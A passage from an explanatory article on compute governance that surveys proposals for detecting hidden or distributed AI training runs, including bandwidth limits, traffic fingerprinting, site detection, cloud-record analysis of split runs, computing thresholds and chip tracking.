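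Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting that traffic. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. If the connections are too slow for pods to train together, the verifier does not need to know what each pod is doing.

A bandwidth limit must be much lower to constrain low-communication training. If Covenant-72B's participants had exchanged 16-bit gradients at every 40-second step, each would have had to send an average of 29 gigabits per second. By the earlier estimate of 2 GB per message, each sent about 12 megabits per second, over 2,000 times less. A limit designed for synchronous training would not have affected the run. Scher and Thiergart warn that even their original proposal might rule out permitted services that need a lot of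 bandwidth, such as image or video services, and a stricter limit would affect more of them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording the traffic instead of limiting it.

1. Every cable that connects the data center with the outside world passes through a gateway device. Inspectors monitor the building to make sure that there are no other connections.

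2. The device computes a hash of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, who learns nothing about the contents.

3. The operator stores the data itself.

4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to provide the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same output.

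The verifier doesn't need to check everything. If the operator misreports a share p of the records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

The device also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry secret messages. Passive optical splitters let the operator confirm that only the hashes reach the verifier, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

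This would be a strong check on low-communication training, because the record would include every outer exchange between sites, however rare or small. The design can't prevent a forbidden computation inside the building, but it is meant to make sending the results out undetected infeasible. It assumes that the verifier knows where the data center is and controls all its connections. The repeated computations also have to match the originals very closely, which is difficult because AI chips don't always produce identical results.

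### What the size of a site reveals

None of these checks helps with a site the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how easily an observer could find AI data centers of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, with little difference between day and night. A utility could easily find a customer like that in its records.

A verifier cannot identify an AI site from its electrical load alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, most of which may not be running AI. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Metal smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also use a lot of electricity continuously.

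Cooling equipment also narrows the list considerably. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling equipment normally found on a much larger one. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a classifier used satellite images to look for data centers. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

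Utility billing data usually consists of averages over 15 minutes or an hour, which can't show a training step. A meter that takes two readings a second might distinguish a synchronous training cluster from a cryptocurrency mine, where the machines don't need to wait for each other.

Smaller sites look more ordinary. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 kW, enough for about 100 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive sign outside the building, and millions of US businesses use a similar amount of power. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The servers in the largest training runs over the internet draw even less power, although their operators had no reason to hide them.

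A site's size matters much less once inspectors know about it, because they can check each chip there. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for unknown sites to fail first as dangerous models require less computing.

### Linking the parts of a run through cloud records

Developers often rent chips from cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies already collect data on their customers and on how they use the hardware, partly for billing. The companies can usually estimate how much computing a customer does without reading the customer's code or data.

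*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using these records to detect compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. The term comes from finance, where people split large payments so that they aren't reported to the authorities. The proposed method has four steps.

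1. The cloud company classifies every job. It compares the total number of calculations, the calculations per second and the bandwidth between machines with three thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potentially training. A job that the customer declares as training always counts.

2. For each customer, the company adds up the training and potential training jobs that ran one after another.

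3. It also looks for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It treats these as parts of one run and adds them up too.

4. It repeats the calculation for combinations of successive and simultaneous jobs. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, an inspector takes a closer look.

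A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for the first step. If a customer ran 150 jobs of 10²⁴ calculations each, every job would be far below the reporting threshold, but the total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ would exceed it.

The method will flag some large scientific simulations as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept this because few customers run jobs that big and because, in their view, an unnecessary inspection is much less serious than a missed training run.

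They did not test the method on real records, but they argue that it would catch every kind of splitting they identified except a run whose parts train almost independently. They expect it to catch DiLoCo, because training a leading model would still require exchanging a lot of data even with 1,000 times less communication, and the exchanges come at regular intervals.

The threshold for exchanged data has to be low enough to catch low-communication training. Seferis and Fist would set it a "few orders of magnitude" below the traffic of a synchronous run. A threshold 1,000 times below synchronous traffic would have missed Covenant-72B, but one 10,000 times below would have caught it. A lower threshold would also flag more unrelated jobs that share data.

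The argument also assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support such training, that they know who their customers are and that they share records with each other or a regulator. The first assumption fits the largest commercial runs better than the internet runs, which combined hardware from dozens of participants. Sharing is essential because each company's records cover only its own part of a run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that work on customer identification and monitoring was advancing too slowly to deal with the risk.

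### The dispute over computing thresholds

Many proposed AI rules apply only to training runs above a certain number of calculations, a rough measure of how capable the model will be. Until recently, a run that large needed a single conspicuous data center. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training weakens the link between large runs and single data centers, so governments may find these runs harder to detect.

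They also expect such runs to be harder to stop. A government can shut down a data center by cutting its power, or order the company in charge to end the run. In a fully peer-to-peer network, participants would coordinate directly and replace any machine that dropped out, so there would be no obvious place to intervene. No training network was fully peer-to-peer when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. The large internet runs described earlier had organizers who admitted participants or checked their work.

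*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic, warning that governments could lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites the policy scholar Mueller, who considers AI just another form of distributed computing. On this view, controlling AI would require controlling computing in general, which Mueller regards as unrealistic.

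The computing-policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider such fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that governments should track owners instead of buildings. Only about a dozen companies have enough chips across all their sites to train a leading model. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and chip rental companies know who their biggest customers are.

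Kryś and colleagues partly agree. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number a run needs, so they expect export controls on chips to remain useful and the largest companies to keep their lead.

Google's training run across four US regions used links of only a few gigabits per second. This weakens another argument reported earlier in Transformer, that secret sites would need enormous amounts of new optical fiber, which would be easy to notice. The article itself warns that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between sites and could make runs easier to spread out.

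Much of the disagreement depends on where the threshold lies. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposed agreements. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10²¹ calculations in 100 days. The table shows what a 100-day run at each limit would need.

| Limit | H100s | Approximate power |
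|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW |

Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since very few organizations own 290,000 such chips. It is much weaker for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because far more organizations can afford 290. Training Covenant-72B took about half of the lower limit.

The relevant threshold is also likely to fall. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Counting the owners of large numbers of chips may therefore work now but stop working within the decade, even if low-communication training improves no further.

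### Proposed remedies

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that dispersed training is a serious problem for rules that rely on large, detectable clusters. It proposes chip tracking, financial investigation, whistleblower protection, and registration rules based on memory as well as computing speed, none of which requires a power signature.

Chip tracking would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered site. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

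Existing chips are a bigger problem because tracking new chips would not find them. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the others but might leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ calculations, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

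Financial investigators could look for the purchases behind a hidden training network. Its operators still have to pay for chips, electricity, premises and internet connections, and dividing these costs among many small sites creates more transactions to explain.

A large dispersed network also involves more people who could report it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that would protect and reward people who report secret projects. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that technicians would have to visit every site, and that the organizers could never be sure all of them would keep the secret. The agreement would also allow inspections of suspicious sites, where network records might lead inspectors to the other sites.

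MIRI's agreement originally required operators to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In 2026 MIRI added a memory limit, under which operators would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the total of 16 H100s, even if its chips were slower. Memory matters because a worker has to hold its share of the model as well as do the calculations. MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret run at the scale of a leading model and require five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried.

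MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a run could stay secret with all these measures in place. It assumes a treaty led by the United States and China, with nearly all existing chips located at the start. A single government could adopt some of the measures sooner, such as identity checks for cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers, but these would not cover chips in other countries.
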